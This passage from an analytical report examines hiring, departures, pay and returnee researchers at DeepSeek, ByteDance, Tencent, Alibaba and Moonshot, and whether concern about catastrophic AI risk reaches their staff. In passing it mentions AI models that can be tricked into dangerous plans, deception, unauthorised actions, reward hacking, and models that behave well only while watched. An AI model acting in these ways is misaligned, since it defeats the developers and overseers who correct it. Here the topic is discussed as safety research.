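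Mixing up people with the same name would usually add foreign affiliations that the DeepSeek researchers never had, so the true share with careers only in China could be higher than 53.5%. It could also be lower, because OpenAlex would miss study abroad that led to no publications there.

The 2026 figures also leave out 85 authors with no known affiliation. If all of them had spent their careers in China, the share would be 65%, and if none had, it would be 41%. The higher end is more plausible, because the ten people with no listed affiliation in the first study had published very little and were probably young.

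Zegart and Johnston also disputed the idea that DeepSeek succeeded with inexperienced people. DeepSeek's core authors, its most regular contributors, had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for the 265 people named in OpenAI's safety report on its o1 model. The median for all DeepSeek authors, a closer match for OpenAI's full list, was only 249.

Citations don't measure age either. A student who helps write one famous paper can collect thousands of citations within a couple of years, while an engineer with 15 years in industry may have none. DeepSeek's papers became famous in 2025, which helps explain why the median rose to 681. Authors in the first study averaged 61 publications, so either few of them were recent graduates or OpenAlex had credited some of them with other people's work.

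DeepSeek's author lists include more than its current researchers. Some papers also name data annotators and business and compliance staff, and the company keeps naming people after they leave. TechNode (2026) reports that the V4 paper marks ten of its nearly 300 research and engineering authors as having left.

The two editions are hard to compare. Anyone named on all seven papers was also named on the first five, so the 31 core authors should be the same people in both. Yet the number with careers only in China fell from 14 to 10. The Hoover Institution also now puts the core group's median citation count in early 2025 at roughly 700, while the original study put it at 501. Foreign affiliations gained during the year could explain the first difference but not the second, because both medians are for the same date. Either the method changed or OpenAlex revised its records.

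The share of authors who had ever had a Chinese affiliation also differs between sources. It is 98% (197 of 201) in the full study but 89% in *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), probably because someone swapped the digits.

### Outside money and experienced engineers

In 2026 DeepSeek began hiring a wider range of people. It closed its first round of outside funding in June, raising 50 billion yuan (about $7.45 billion), according to Global Times. Tencent, the battery maker CATL and a national AI investment fund were among the backers.

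Nine days after the money arrived, DeepSeek announced that it was trying to at least double the size of every department. It told applicants that humanity was on the eve of AGI (Hale, 2026, *'Humanity now stands on the eve of AGI'*). It advertised 33 kinds of job, from designing software for computing clusters to law and human resources.

One of the jobs was for people of extraordinary ability from any field. DeepSeek asked candidates for evidence of what they had done, as Musk did in his call for three bullet points, and counted an unconventional career as an advantage. For most other jobs, DeepSeek was becoming more selective. TMTPost quotes a headhunter who said that a strong record had been enough a year earlier, but that many posts now required deep knowledge of one area.

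By March 2026, DeepSeek had moved well beyond hiring only beginners. Cui Tianyi joined that month after nearly nine years at Jane Street, an American trading firm, and four at a trading firm he had co-founded, according to *DeepSeek adds former Jane Street engineer to harness team* (Chow, 2026). He runs the team that builds DeepSeek's harness, the software that turns a model into an agent that can carry out tasks. His team's engineering posts set no fixed limit on years of experience, and its research posts required at least two years of research.

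In September DeepSeek advertised for about 150 engineers with two to ten years' experience, and none of these posts were in AI research. Liang could hire experienced people to keep a busy online service running and still prefer beginners for research. His 2023 argument for beginners was about new problems, and engineers already know a good deal about running such services.

The new staff could change the mix of views on risk. DeepSeek had just over 300 employees when it released V4 in April. If it grew to 600 and filled all 150 of the September posts, those engineers would make up a quarter of the company. They would bring opinions from previous employers, much as Meta's recruits did. But they would work on servers and agents, so they might have little influence on what the researchers think.

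### Who left, and why others stayed

Several prominent researchers left shortly before the first funding round. Feng reports that Luo Fuli joined Xiaomi, the phone maker, in November 2025 to lead its AI lab. Wang Bingxuan went to Tencent at the end of that year, and Ruan Chong became chief scientist of a self-driving company in January 2026. Guo Daya, who had done important work on the R1 reasoning model, joined ByteDance in April to help lead its work on agents.

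Xiaomi's founder reportedly offered Luo around 10 million yuan a year. News outlets covered the offer in December 2024, almost a year before the date Feng gives for her starting the job. No report attributes any of the four departures to worries about AI risk, and Luo, Wang and Guo all went to companies that build competing models.

Few people seem to have left DeepSeek. techbuzzchina's *DeepSeek’s Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale* counts 25 departures among the 391 people named on 27 DeepSeek papers, or 6.4%. This figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's retention rate, because it mixes people who joined years ago with recent arrivals. It would also miss anyone who left without attracting attention.

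The core authors left at a higher rate. Luo, Wang, Ruan and Guo were all in the group of 31, so at least 13% of it left within about six months.

Liang told investors in the first half of 2026 that an unstable team was the biggest risk on the way to AGI, and that he would not compromise on keeping it stable. Feng reports that Liang asked them not to poach his staff. Their investment also gave them a financial reason to leave the team alone. Tencent had hired Wang before it invested in DeepSeek, but hiring more DeepSeek staff would now damage a company it partly owned.

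DeepSeek also gave employees share options, with the largest grants going to important and long-serving staff. By November the company was worth more than 500 billion yuan. At that valuation, options on 0.01% of the company would cover shares worth about 50 million yuan, or $7.5 million, before subtracting what the employee must pay for them.

Reports of departures became rare after the first funding round. That is some evidence that money helped keep staff, even at a company whose founder had said that many of them cared more about research than about getting rich. The request not to poach may also have helped. In July, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that DeepSeek had told prospective investors of a pause in its second round. By November the round had resumed and was nearly complete, at more than 100 billion yuan, and the company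 was preparing to list its shares, possibly in 2027.

A stock market listing would give DeepSeek's staff, like Anthropic's, a lot to lose if the company delayed a model for safety reasons. DeepSeek isn't known to ask applicants how they would feel about that.

### What DeepSeek and its staff have said about risk

DeepSeek's public statements about AGI are mostly enthusiastic. In the June recruitment notice, it invited people to sit in the front row and witness the birth of a new era. Anthropic's staff might agree that a new era is beginning, but their company also warns of unprecedented risks on its careers page.

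Liang did raise one danger in his 2023 interview, that a few people or companies might monopolise the technology. He wanted small developers to be able to use advanced models cheaply. Zuckerberg makes much the same argument for wide access, and the same objection about loss of control applies to both. In 2024 Liang also promised that DeepSeek would keep releasing its models openly, and said its main obstacle was the ban on exports of advanced chips.

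The Future of Life Institute found in July 2025 that DeepSeek's leaders did not discuss extreme risks. In November 2025, however, DeepSeek researcher Chen Deli, who is among the 31 core authors, reportedly told a conference in Wuzhen that he was positive about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. He expected AI to threaten some jobs within five to ten years and to be able to do the rest within 20. He thought technology companies would then need to defend society.

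Chen was talking about unemployment rather than extinction, but his remarks suggest he doesn't think AI is harmless. He was speaking at an event organised by the government, so he presumably felt that this kind of worry was acceptable. His remarks don't show whether he privately worries about losing control of AI.

The abstracts of DeepSeek's first five papers cover cost, efficiency and performance, but not safety. But the first paper, on DeepSeek LLM, includes a safety evaluation that tests for problems such as discriminatory answers and help with breaking the law. The peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, acknowledges that users can trick the model into producing dangerous plans, and that better reasoning makes such plans more practical. It also notes that people who download the model can train away its protections.

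So some of DeepSeek's researchers have thought about how people might misuse their models, and Liang was the corresponding author of the *Nature* paper. But reviewers may have asked for some of this discussion, which is mainly about misuse by people rather than an AI system acting against its developers.

DeepSeek credited seven people on a compliance team in its first paper, and 18 people in business and compliance in its second. "Compliance" could cover anything from business licences to rules on political content, so these jobs may have had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. In 2026 DeepSeek also advertised for alignment researchers. According to TMTPost, the work covers both safety and usefulness, and the recruits will probably work on the rewards used to train reasoning models. Someone in that job might study how a model could deceive its developers, or might spend all their time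 making it better at following instructions.

DeepSeek's silence about extinction is much weaker evidence of its views than it would be at a company whose staff often speak in public. Unlike Musk or Zuckerberg, Liang has said very little in public about anything. He was avoiding publicity long before Beijing reportedly restricted DeepSeek's contact with the media, and Yu describes the 2023 interview as Liang's first in more than a decade in business.

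We can learn little from this kind of silence, as an invented example shows. Suppose 30% of a lab's researchers worry about catastrophe, and 99% of the unworried ones never speak about it publicly. If half of the worried researchers speak out, a researcher who has stayed silent has an 18% chance of being worried. If pressure from the company or the state means that only 5% speak out, the chance is 29%, almost the same as the 30% for all researchers.

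DeepSeek's conduct is somewhat more informative. When Liang promised to keep releasing models openly, he thought AGI might be only two years away. He evidently didn't think the danger of open release outweighed its benefits, or at least expected to be able to deal with the danger later. But DeepSeek's models were behind the best American ones in 2024, so even a worried founder might have thought releasing them would add little risk. That reasoning becomes weaker as DeepSeek gets closer to the frontier. Holding back a model that DeepSeek had found dangerous in its own tests would be good evidence of concern, even if nobody at the company explained the decision.

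## ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Moonshot: returnee leaders and hiring from rivals

While DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng prefers beginners, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba have all given senior AI jobs to researchers from Google or OpenAI since the start of 2025. Moonshot's founder worked at Google and Meta. The Business Times' *归国者*, an article about returnees, describes people with similar careers: a first degree in China, a doctorate in the West, some years at a large foreign technology company, and then a job back in China. It counts even one DeepSeek researcher as a returnee, Pan Zizheng, who turned down Nvidia for DeepSeek in 2023.

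Most Chinese researchers who study abroad still don't go back to China. The Economist looked at Chinese authors with overseas postgraduate degrees at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found that 12% had returned in 2019 and 28% in 2025. The returnees whom the labs recruit are therefore partly self-selected. The Business Times attributes the rise in returns to American visa and technology restrictions, more money for research in China, and the growth of China's AI industry.

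### ByteDance: new PhDs and a Google veteran

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, started late on large language models. Before 2023 its AI Lab had about 100 people working on language, but only about ten of them studied large models, according to *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团？*, a profile of the company's researchers by the Chinese technology site 雷峰网. The others worked on translation and on improving existing products. In 2023 ByteDance set up a separate team called Seed to build its main models and began hiring for it around the world. Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, met many researchers himself, including doctoral students.

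ByteDance started Top Seed, its scheme for recent graduates, in 2024 and paid some new PhDs at least a million yuan (about $140,000) a year. ByteDance's *Top Seed Talent Program* lists firm technical conviction and passion, exceptional research ability, and curiosity as requirements. Liang wanted much the same qualities at DeepSeek, but ByteDance also expects candidates to have already produced high-quality papers or significant open-source work.

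ByteDance gives some of these young recruits a lot of responsibility. Qin Yujia joined through Top Seed in July 2024 and two years later was running post-training for office work and AI agents. Post-training is the stage that shapes how a finished model behaves. Zeng Yan, who is 29, joined the old AI Lab in 2021 through ordinary campus recruitment, after a master's degree in Montreal. She now helps lead work on Seedance, ByteDance's video generator.

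Wu Yonghui joined ByteDance in early 2025 to lead Seed's research and reported directly to the company's chief executive, Liang Rubo, according to TechNode (2025). He had spent about 17 years at Google, where he became a vice president of research at DeepMind and worked on the Gemini models. Zhu Wenjia, a long-serving ByteDance manager who had led Seed since its creation, initially shared the leadership with Wu but was reporting to him by October.

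Liang Wenfeng favored beginners because he thought experienced people reject new ideas too quickly, but Wu did not do this in at least one case. In late 2025 Zeng wanted to train a video model with at least 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Some colleagues preferred 100 billion because they worried about the cost and the chance of failure. 雷峰网 reports that Wu supported the larger version, as did Zhou Chang, who ran work on image and video generation.

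Zhou was a technical leader of Qwen, Alibaba's family of AI models, until he left for ByteDance in 2024. Alibaba then took him to arbitration over a non-compete agreement, according to Caixin (2026).

ByteDance's best-known hire from a rival is Guo Daya, a former DeepSeek researcher. In April 2026 media reports put his pay at up to 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year. Li Liang, a vice president of ByteDance's Douyin Group, denied the figure and did not confirm that Guo had joined, according to *В Китае усилилась конкуренция за специалистов в сфере ИИ* (Воробьева, 2026), which relays the South China Morning Post's reporting. Li said that Seed pays everyone under one system, which combines cash, ByteDance shares and options tied to its chatbot, Doubao. He added that staff could in theory make hundreds of millions of yuan by exercising their options after four years.

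Li's denial and the rumour may conflict less than they seem to. A package that turned out to be worth 400 million yuan after four years would average 100 million a year without being a salary, and it might be worth far less if Doubao did badly. With such a package, Guo would have much the same financial reason to favour fast growth as an Anthropic employee with unvested shares.

High pay has not kept everyone, and some recruits who crossed the Pacific for a better job may be willing to do so again. Qiao Siyuan, who had a Johns Hopkins doctorate and had worked at Google, followed Wu to ByteDance in early 2025. By November he had left for Meta, according to TMTPost's *Core Member of ByteDance’s Seed LLM Team Quits for Meta* (2025). Jiang Lu, who had led a video project at Google before joining ByteDance, went to Apple the same year.

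### Tencent and Moonshot

Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, chose a much younger leader. In December 2025 it made 28-year-old Yao Shunyu, also known as Vinces Yao, its chief AI scientist and put him in charge of its large language models and the computing systems behind them. Caixin's *In Depth* (2026) reports that Yao studied at Tsinghua University and took a doctorate at Princeton before joining OpenAI in 2024. He helped OpenAI launch Operator and Deep Research, two early AI agents.

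Yao doesn't fit neatly into either group. He had spent little more than a year at OpenAI, so he was hardly a veteran, but he had already done influential research, including the ReAct method, which gets a model to alternate between reasoning and acting. Tencent evidently wanted someone who understood agents, because it wants to build them into WeChat.

In April 2025, before he joined Tencent, Yao wrote that AI had reached half-time. The first half, he said, was about inventing methods and better models, and the second would be about using them to solve practical problems. At Tencent he has argued for building models that make good use of information about the user, such as chat history, instead of chasing benchmark scores. He also supports research, and has urged Chinese researchers to take more risks, by which he means trying original ideas that might fail.

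Chinese media had speculated that Yao's pay exceeded 100 million yuan, roughly the figure that later circulated about Guo. The Decoder's *Tencent poaches AI researcher from OpenAI* reports that Tencent called the claim about Yao a rumour but gave no other figure. *China's Tencent Hires Second Former OpenAI Researcher to LLM Department, Source Says* (Zheng, 2026) reports that Tencent hired Tian Yonglong, also formerly of OpenAI, in July 2026 to work on models that handle both images and text. Tencent has also recruited within China, hiring Wang Bingxuan from DeepSeek.

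Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, the startup behind the Kimi models, is a returnee. He studied at Tsinghua, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, and did research at Google Brain and Meta. As the founder, he wasn't selected by Moonshot, and his career is a poor guide to whom he hires. A founder with an American doctorate could hire mostly new graduates from Beijing, and Liang, who had no foreign education, still employed many researchers with American ties.

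### Alibaba and the departure of Lin Junyang

For several years, Alibaba's approach looked more like DeepSeek's. Lin Junyang, who led Qwen, joined in 2019 straight after a master's degree in linguistics at Peking University. Yu Bowen, who ran Qwen's post-training, came directly from a doctorate at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Hui Binyuan, who ran its coding models, came directly from a master's at Tianjin University. Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen's Tech Lead* (2026), which translates reports from two Chinese outlets, LatePost and 36Kr, says all three built their careers inside the company. In 2025 Lin became the youngest person at Alibaba to reach P10, one of its highest technical ranks.

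Qwen's core team, which built one of the world's most popular families of open models, had just over 100 members, according to Cheng in *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*. Cheng puts ByteDance's Seed team at close to 2,000, although 雷峰网 gives about 1,000.

In January 2026 Alibaba hired Zhou Hao from Google DeepMind, where he had worked on Gemini 3.0. He had a first degree from the University of Science and Technology of China and a doctorate from Wisconsin, and had spent three years at Meta. Hui left Alibaba for Meta the same month. Lin resigned on 3 March, and Yu left at the same time. All three were leaders whom Alibaba had hired as graduates. Zhou, a returnee, took over Yu's work.

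Lin seems to have left mainly because of a reorganisation. Qwen had its own people for each stage of training and for several kinds of model. Alibaba planned to divide them by function and merge them with other groups in Tongyi Lab, its AI research arm. Lin would have managed less, and he had argued for a year that people working on different stages of training should be closer together. *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says* (Lu, 2026) quotes an insider who blamed his departure on Alibaba's habit of having teams compete on the same project. Lin had been competing with Steven Hoi, a former professor in Singapore whom Alibaba hired in 2025, and the insider expected Zhou to become another competitor.

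These explanations are compatible, because hiring senior outsiders would give Alibaba a reason to reorganize the teams and more people to lead them. Alibaba's head of personnel told staff that the changes were meant to make room for more talent and resources, and admitted that the company had explained them badly.

Commercial pressure may have contributed to Lin's departure. Giving models away made Qwen famous, but it was hard to measure how much money this brought to Alibaba's cloud business. Some executives reportedly called Qwen 3.5 a half-finished product. At an emergency meeting on 4 March, Qwen staff asked why outside companies could easily buy computing power from Alibaba when their own team was short of it. None of these accounts suggests that Lin left because of a dispute about safety.

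Returnees did not take over Qwen, despite the fears in March. In September Alibaba made Liu Dayiheng head of Qwen's language models, according to Osawa's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*. Liu was already a senior researcher there and had put the team's questions to executives at the March meeting. In November Alibaba denied that Zhou had left and said it would sue the publisher of the rumour, according to TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026).

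Lin founded Pragmatik Labs to study AI agents. Tencent reportedly invested $20 million in it (Fung, 2026, *Former Alibaba Qwen AI model leader founds new AI company*). This gives Tencent a stake in the work of Alibaba's former Qwen leader without having to persuade him to take a job.

### How the labs compare

| Lab | Graduates or veterans | Trained in China or abroad | Research freedom or product targets |
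|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Both, with a veteran in charge | Both | Some long-term research, alongside models for Doubao and other products |
| Tencent | Young leader with a strong research record | Leader trained in both | Strong focus on products, especially WeChat |
| Alibaba | Graduates at first, then senior outsiders as well | Early Qwen leaders in China, later recruits abroad | Broad freedom for Qwen, then more central control |
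| Moonshot | Founder had worked at Google and Meta | Founder trained in both | Not established |
| DeepSeek | Young researchers, with more experienced engineers from 2026 | Small majority of authors only in China | Researchers can start their own projects |

The entries for Tencent and Moonshot mostly describe their leaders, who may be unlike the people they manage. Age and foreign training are also separate questions. Zeng had studied in Canada but was a new graduate when ByteDance hired her, while Lin had trained entirely in China but had seven years' experience when he left Alibaba.

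The last column is the hardest to judge, because a lab can give some staff freedom and set targets for others. Wu divided Seed's work into long-term exploration, research for the next generation of models, and training of the current ones. Yet Gu Quanquan, who led Seed's work on AI for science, left in June 2026. A columnist for the Korean outlet OhmyNews argued that ByteDance had neglected his team's drug-discovery research because it put charging for Doubao and building data centres first. The columnist doesn't quote Gu giving that as his reason for leaving.

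Some of these choices reflect the companies' commercial positions. ByteDance had only about ten people studying large language models before 2023, so it could not have promoted experienced leaders from within. Alibaba did promote from within, until it decided that Qwen needed more people and closer coordination with the rest of the company.

### What these filters do to the mix of views

ByteDance's published criteria for graduates are about ability and enthusiasm, and the people appointed to senior posts at all three large companies had already built models or agents. Asking for "firm technical conviction" probably favours people who expect AI to become very powerful, as DeepSeek's hiring does, but those people could be either hopeful or afraid about it.

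The famous returnees are also too few to change the average by themselves. A dozen recruits from Google would make up about 1% of Seed, even by the lower estimate of its size. They could have more effect through their authority, or by drawing in former colleagues, as Wu seems to have done with Qiao.

Hiring between Chinese rivals involves more people, and it probably makes the labs more alike. Suppose two hypothetical labs are the same size, and 10% of researchers at one and 40% at the other worry about catastrophe. Each year, a tenth of each lab's staff moves to the other. If those who move are typical of their colleagues and keep their opinions, the gap between the labs shrinks by a fifth each year, from 30 percentage points to 24 after one year and about 10 after five. A lab that wanted to keep an unusual outlook would have to filter new hires strictly enough to counteract this, or hold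 on to its staff, as Liang has tried to do.

Politics could also affect who joins these labs. Lin Shen, who earned a doctorate in AI in Singapore, told Lianhe Zaobao, which first published the Business Times article, that appeals to national belonging can draw scientists back to China. A researcher who returned to help China catch up might resist slowing down out of fear of the other side, as some of Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic did. But people return for many reasons. Zhu Song-Chun, who moved to Beijing in 2020 after 28 years in the United States, reportedly told a friend that he hadn't come to help China win, and that China gave him resources he could never have had in America. Neither man was describing a job interview, so their remarks are not evidence that ByteDance or Tencent asks applicants about their politics.

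### Recruiting for safety

ByteDance provides the clearest evidence of safety recruitment at these companies. On 14 October 2026, its Seed lab announced that it wanted to hire ten researchers for a new department, Alignment & Preparedness, based in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) describes this as a rare public disclosure by a major Chinese developer. It cites a report in The Paper, a state-backed newspaper, that Seed was the first frontier lab in China to have a standalone department for safety and alignment.

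In China, "safety" work can mean keeping banned content, including political content, out of public chatbots. The law requires companies to do this, so any lab that serves the public needs staff for it. A job advertisement that mentions only safety is therefore almost no evidence of whether a lab worries about catastrophe. "Alignment" is also ambiguous. An early version of ByteDance's *Top Seed Talent Program* lists an alignment team that mainly trained models to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, although it also studied how to interpret what models do.

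The new department's work is closer to what alignment researchers at Anthropic do, and has little to do with political content. ByteDance advertised for people to train agents that remain controllable while they use tools, write and run code, and carry out long tasks. Recruits would try to reduce deception, unauthorised actions and reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted.

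The department has three areas of work, according to Seed's announcement as reported in 凤凰网's *字节跳动Seed成立AGI安全新部门，全球招募10位研究员* (2026). The first is to write rules for how models should behave and develop ways to test them. The second is to improve safety training at every stage of a model's development, partly by having models attack and defend against one another automatically. The third concerns unknown risks and includes building systems to detect dangerous behaviour, block it and trace its cause.

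These plans would help against a model that tried to escape human control, but ByteDance didn't need to fear human extinction to adopt them, because an agent that deletes a customer's files without permission is bad for business. Seed said that safety had become a core capability that determines whether models can be used at scale. That is close to Zuckerberg's argument that customers give labs a reason to be careful, and it has the same weakness if a model behaves well only while it is being watched.

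Ten recruits would increase Seed's staff by about 1% if it has 1,000 people, or 0.5% if it has 2,000. But ByteDance promised the department computing power comparable to that of the teams building its main models, and said it would seek independent testing. If it provides the computing power, a small group could do a good deal of research, though neither promise gives the department the power to delay a model.

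The jobs' location in San Jose could matter as much as their number. Hiring there lets ByteDance recruit safety specialists in California, and safety researchers were by far the most worried group in Field's survey, so the company could hire worried people without asking any applicant about extinction. These hires might have little effect on the rest of Seed if they worked mainly with one another, a disadvantage of hiring for a separate department instead of screening everyone as Anthropic does.

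The Paper's claim is about standalone departments, so Tencent, Alibaba and Moonshot may still have safety researchers. ByteDance had safety researchers before it created such a department. The AI Lab's work on responsible AI moved into Seed in 2025, and ByteDance was advertising for researchers to make agents "more reliable, safe, and trustworthy" about a year before the October announcement. DeepSeek also advertised for alignment researchers in 2026, although it had no such department, according to The Paper.

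## Whether researchers trained abroad bring safety ideas to Chinese labs

ByteDance put Wu Yonghui, a Google veteran, in charge of Seed's research more than a year before it created its alignment department. This fits the plausible hypothesis that researchers trained abroad bring safety ideas to Chinese labs. American and British universities, nonprofits and companies produced most of the early arguments about catastrophic AI risk, so Chinese researchers who studied or worked there were more likely to encounter them. If returnees were convinced and brought the arguments back, the labs they lead should take the danger more seriously than labs staffed from Chinese universities.

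### The people who warn of catastrophe

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) provides the best support for the hypothesis. It uses dozens of interviews to trace the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the government safety institutes in Britain and the United States. A few Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s. In 2023 some of China's leading academics signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and China took part in the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. Experts with strong connections abroad and in Beijing then pushed for a Chinese institute. Singer and colleagues conclude that safety ideas from abroad can spread into a very different political system.

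Most of the prominent people in this debate took their doctorates in the United States:

| Person | Doctorate | Position | Public stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | United States | Heads Tsinghua University's College of AI | Said in 2024 that doing nothing would certainly lead to humanity's elimination |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | United States | Professor at Tsinghua, former president of Baidu | Signed the extinction statement and advised on the International AI Safety Report |
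| Xue Lan | United States | Policy scholar and dean at Tsinghua | Co-wrote an article in *Science* warning of an irreversible loss of control |
| Zhou Bowen | United States | Directs Shanghai AI Laboratory | Argues that safety should improve as fast as capability |
| Zeng Yi | China | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Warned the UN Security Council about possible extinction |
| Zhu Song-Chun | United States | Founded an institute for general AI in Beijing | Wants AGI to have the priority China once gave nuclear weapons and satellites |

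The list would make returnees look unusually worried even if they weren't, because senior Chinese computer scientists of this generation often studied abroad. Suppose, for example, that 40 of the country's 50 most senior AI scientists had foreign doctorates, and that a fifth of them and a fifth of the other ten spoke out about catastrophe. Eight of the ten who spoke out would be returnees, even though foreign training made no difference. International meetings also tend to invite people who speak good English and have foreign colleagues, so outsiders hear more from returnees.

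The dates also weaken the hypothesis. Zhang finished his doctorate in 1989, Xue left American academia in the 1990s, and Yao left Princeton for Tsinghua in 2004. Few computer scientists anywhere were discussing human extinction from AI then. The three men probably met the current arguments through conferences and colleagues after returning to China. Studying in America may have helped them make those contacts, but Zeng made similar ones without it. He served on a UN advisory body on AI and contributed to the International AI Safety Report.

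None of the six runs a commercial frontier lab. Zhou comes closest, leading Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that builds its own models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an assessment that the laboratory's tests for severe risks have moved closer to American ones. So a returnee does lead an organisation that works on such dangers, but the laboratory doesn't depend on customers the way ByteDance and Moonshot do.

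Yao probably has more influence on companies through his teaching. He founded the Yao Class, an elite undergraduate programme whose graduates have gone on to some of China's leading AI startups. Tsinghua graduates at a lab who have never lived abroad might therefore have learned about extinction risk from a returnee. Comparing labs by where their leaders studied wouldn't reveal this.

Returnees influence their colleagues in other ways. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told Times Higher Education, in *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*, that they bring tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which research questions are most useful. Stanford SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* finds that returning scientists improve the work of local collaborators, though mostly in chemistry and physics. A sense that deceptive models are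 worth studying could spread in the same way. The belief that AI development might kill everyone would spread less easily, because colleagues don't need to share it to work together.

### How many come back

The rise in returns from 12% to 28% comes from The Economist, which took a random sample of 600 papers from the December 2025 NeurIPS conference and traced the education of almost 4,000 authors. It compared the results with 2019 data from MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed. MacroPolo's sample contained 675 researchers, 29% of whom had first degrees from China. The 12% is therefore a share of fewer than 200 people, which means at most about two dozen had returned.

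NeurIPS authors are also an imperfect sample of the labs' staff. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, while many of the best American researchers work at secretive companies that publish little. The sample would also miss engineers who don't write papers and executives who have stopped writing them, and those executives matter most to a hypothesis about who leads a lab.

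More Chinese researchers are also staying in China throughout their studies and careers. About a third of authors with Chinese first degrees were working in China in 2019, and 68% were in 2025. If everyone who did all their studying in China also works there, these figures imply that returnees fell from just over a quarter of those working in China to less than a fifth. So although people who go abroad have become more likely to return, labs in China can increasingly hire people who never left. The Hoover Institution found that more than half of DeepSeek's authors with known affiliations have had careers only in China.

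A different method gives a much lower figure for returns than The Economist's 28%. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed the 100 researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and were then at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten worked in China and three were elsewhere. The two figures are compatible because the 100 had not gone home by 2019, and The Economist's later sample includes many younger researchers.

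The ten who returned were unusually influential. Two, including Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, started companies; two took senior AI jobs at large technology companies; and five became professors at leading Chinese universities.

Some researchers who return to China later leave again. Wu Yi, a former OpenAI researcher, went back in 2020 to teach at Tsinghua and left for Meta's superintelligence lab in April 2026. The Business Times reports that he had found it hard to adapt to the university. A Chinese lab that relied on people like him for its knowledge of the safety debate could lose that knowledge quickly.

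### Restrictions on travel

China's government has made it harder for researchers to keep up foreign contacts. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025) reports that the authorities feared travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the Americans might detain executives as bargaining chips. GZERO Media (2025) described the instructions as warnings rather than a formal ban.

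*China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in the Straits Times, says that by May 2026 government agencies had begun requiring important AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval for foreign trips. The government chooses people by their importance to the country, as well as by seniority or employer. In September it extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives, according to Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and it is unclear how many people these rules cover.

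AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) describes separate rules, in force since 15 September, that allow exit bans on people deemed to endanger the country's industrial or technological security.

A DeepSeek researcher who needs approval for every trip will find it harder to attend a safety workshop in London or Berkeley. The travel rules may also discourage Chinese researchers abroad from coming back, since they might not be free to leave again. Bloomberg suggests that ambitious engineers may go abroad earlier in their careers. More of them would then encounter Western ideas, but Chinese labs would benefit only if those engineers returned.

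Foreign experts can still visit China. In July 2026 Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who chairs the International AI Safety Report, spoke at a safety forum in Shanghai. Researchers can also read papers without permission to travel, so the restrictions probably limit personal contact more than access to arguments.

### What people can learn without leaving

The hypothesis assumes that someone educated entirely in China has heard much less about catastrophic risk. This was more plausible in 2019 than it is now. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Chinese researchers, especially younger ones, follow the debate on X and other international platforms.

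Chinese universities now do a good deal of safety research. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies and promotes AI safety, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of frontier models in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), and named 11 groups responsible for many of them. The papers' subjects included the misuse of AI in biology and tests for power-seeking by language models. By the middle of 2026 Concordia's database was recording 50 to 60 papers a month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast episode about its host's visit that July. Some of the growth may come from wider interest in AI or changes in what counts as a safety paper, but a graduate student in China could easily find research on the subject.

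Yang Yaodong, who earned his doctorate in London, leads a group at Peking University that wrote a long survey of alignment research in 2023. The survey's first author, Ji Jiaming, was a doctoral student in Beijing. In this way, a returnee could pass on ideas to people who then join a lab without having trained abroad.

The Cognitive Revolution's host also attended the launch of a safety research hub at Tsinghua's College of AI, which Yao heads. Speakers named safety centres in Berkeley and London as their models and credited American and British groups in the research they presented. The hub plans to send students abroad and invite foreign researchers to Beijing. These links support the idea that foreign contacts matter, but a student could join the hub without having enrolled at a Western university.

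Material on AI safety is also available in Chinese. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* translates part of a November 2025 safety report by CAICT, a state research institute that also tests companies' models. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that Xi Jinping called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" at the World AI Conference in July 2026. MIRI, an American nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, has an interest in finding encouraging statements. Still, an engineer who has read only Chinese news could have learned that Xi considers loss of control a problem.

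Companies can follow American discussions of AI safety without employing returnees. The podcast's host learned of a large Chinese technology company that uses an AI agent to read these discussions and report on them every day. He didn't name the company, so outsiders can't check who reads the reports or whether they affect its decisions.

### What companies have promised and done

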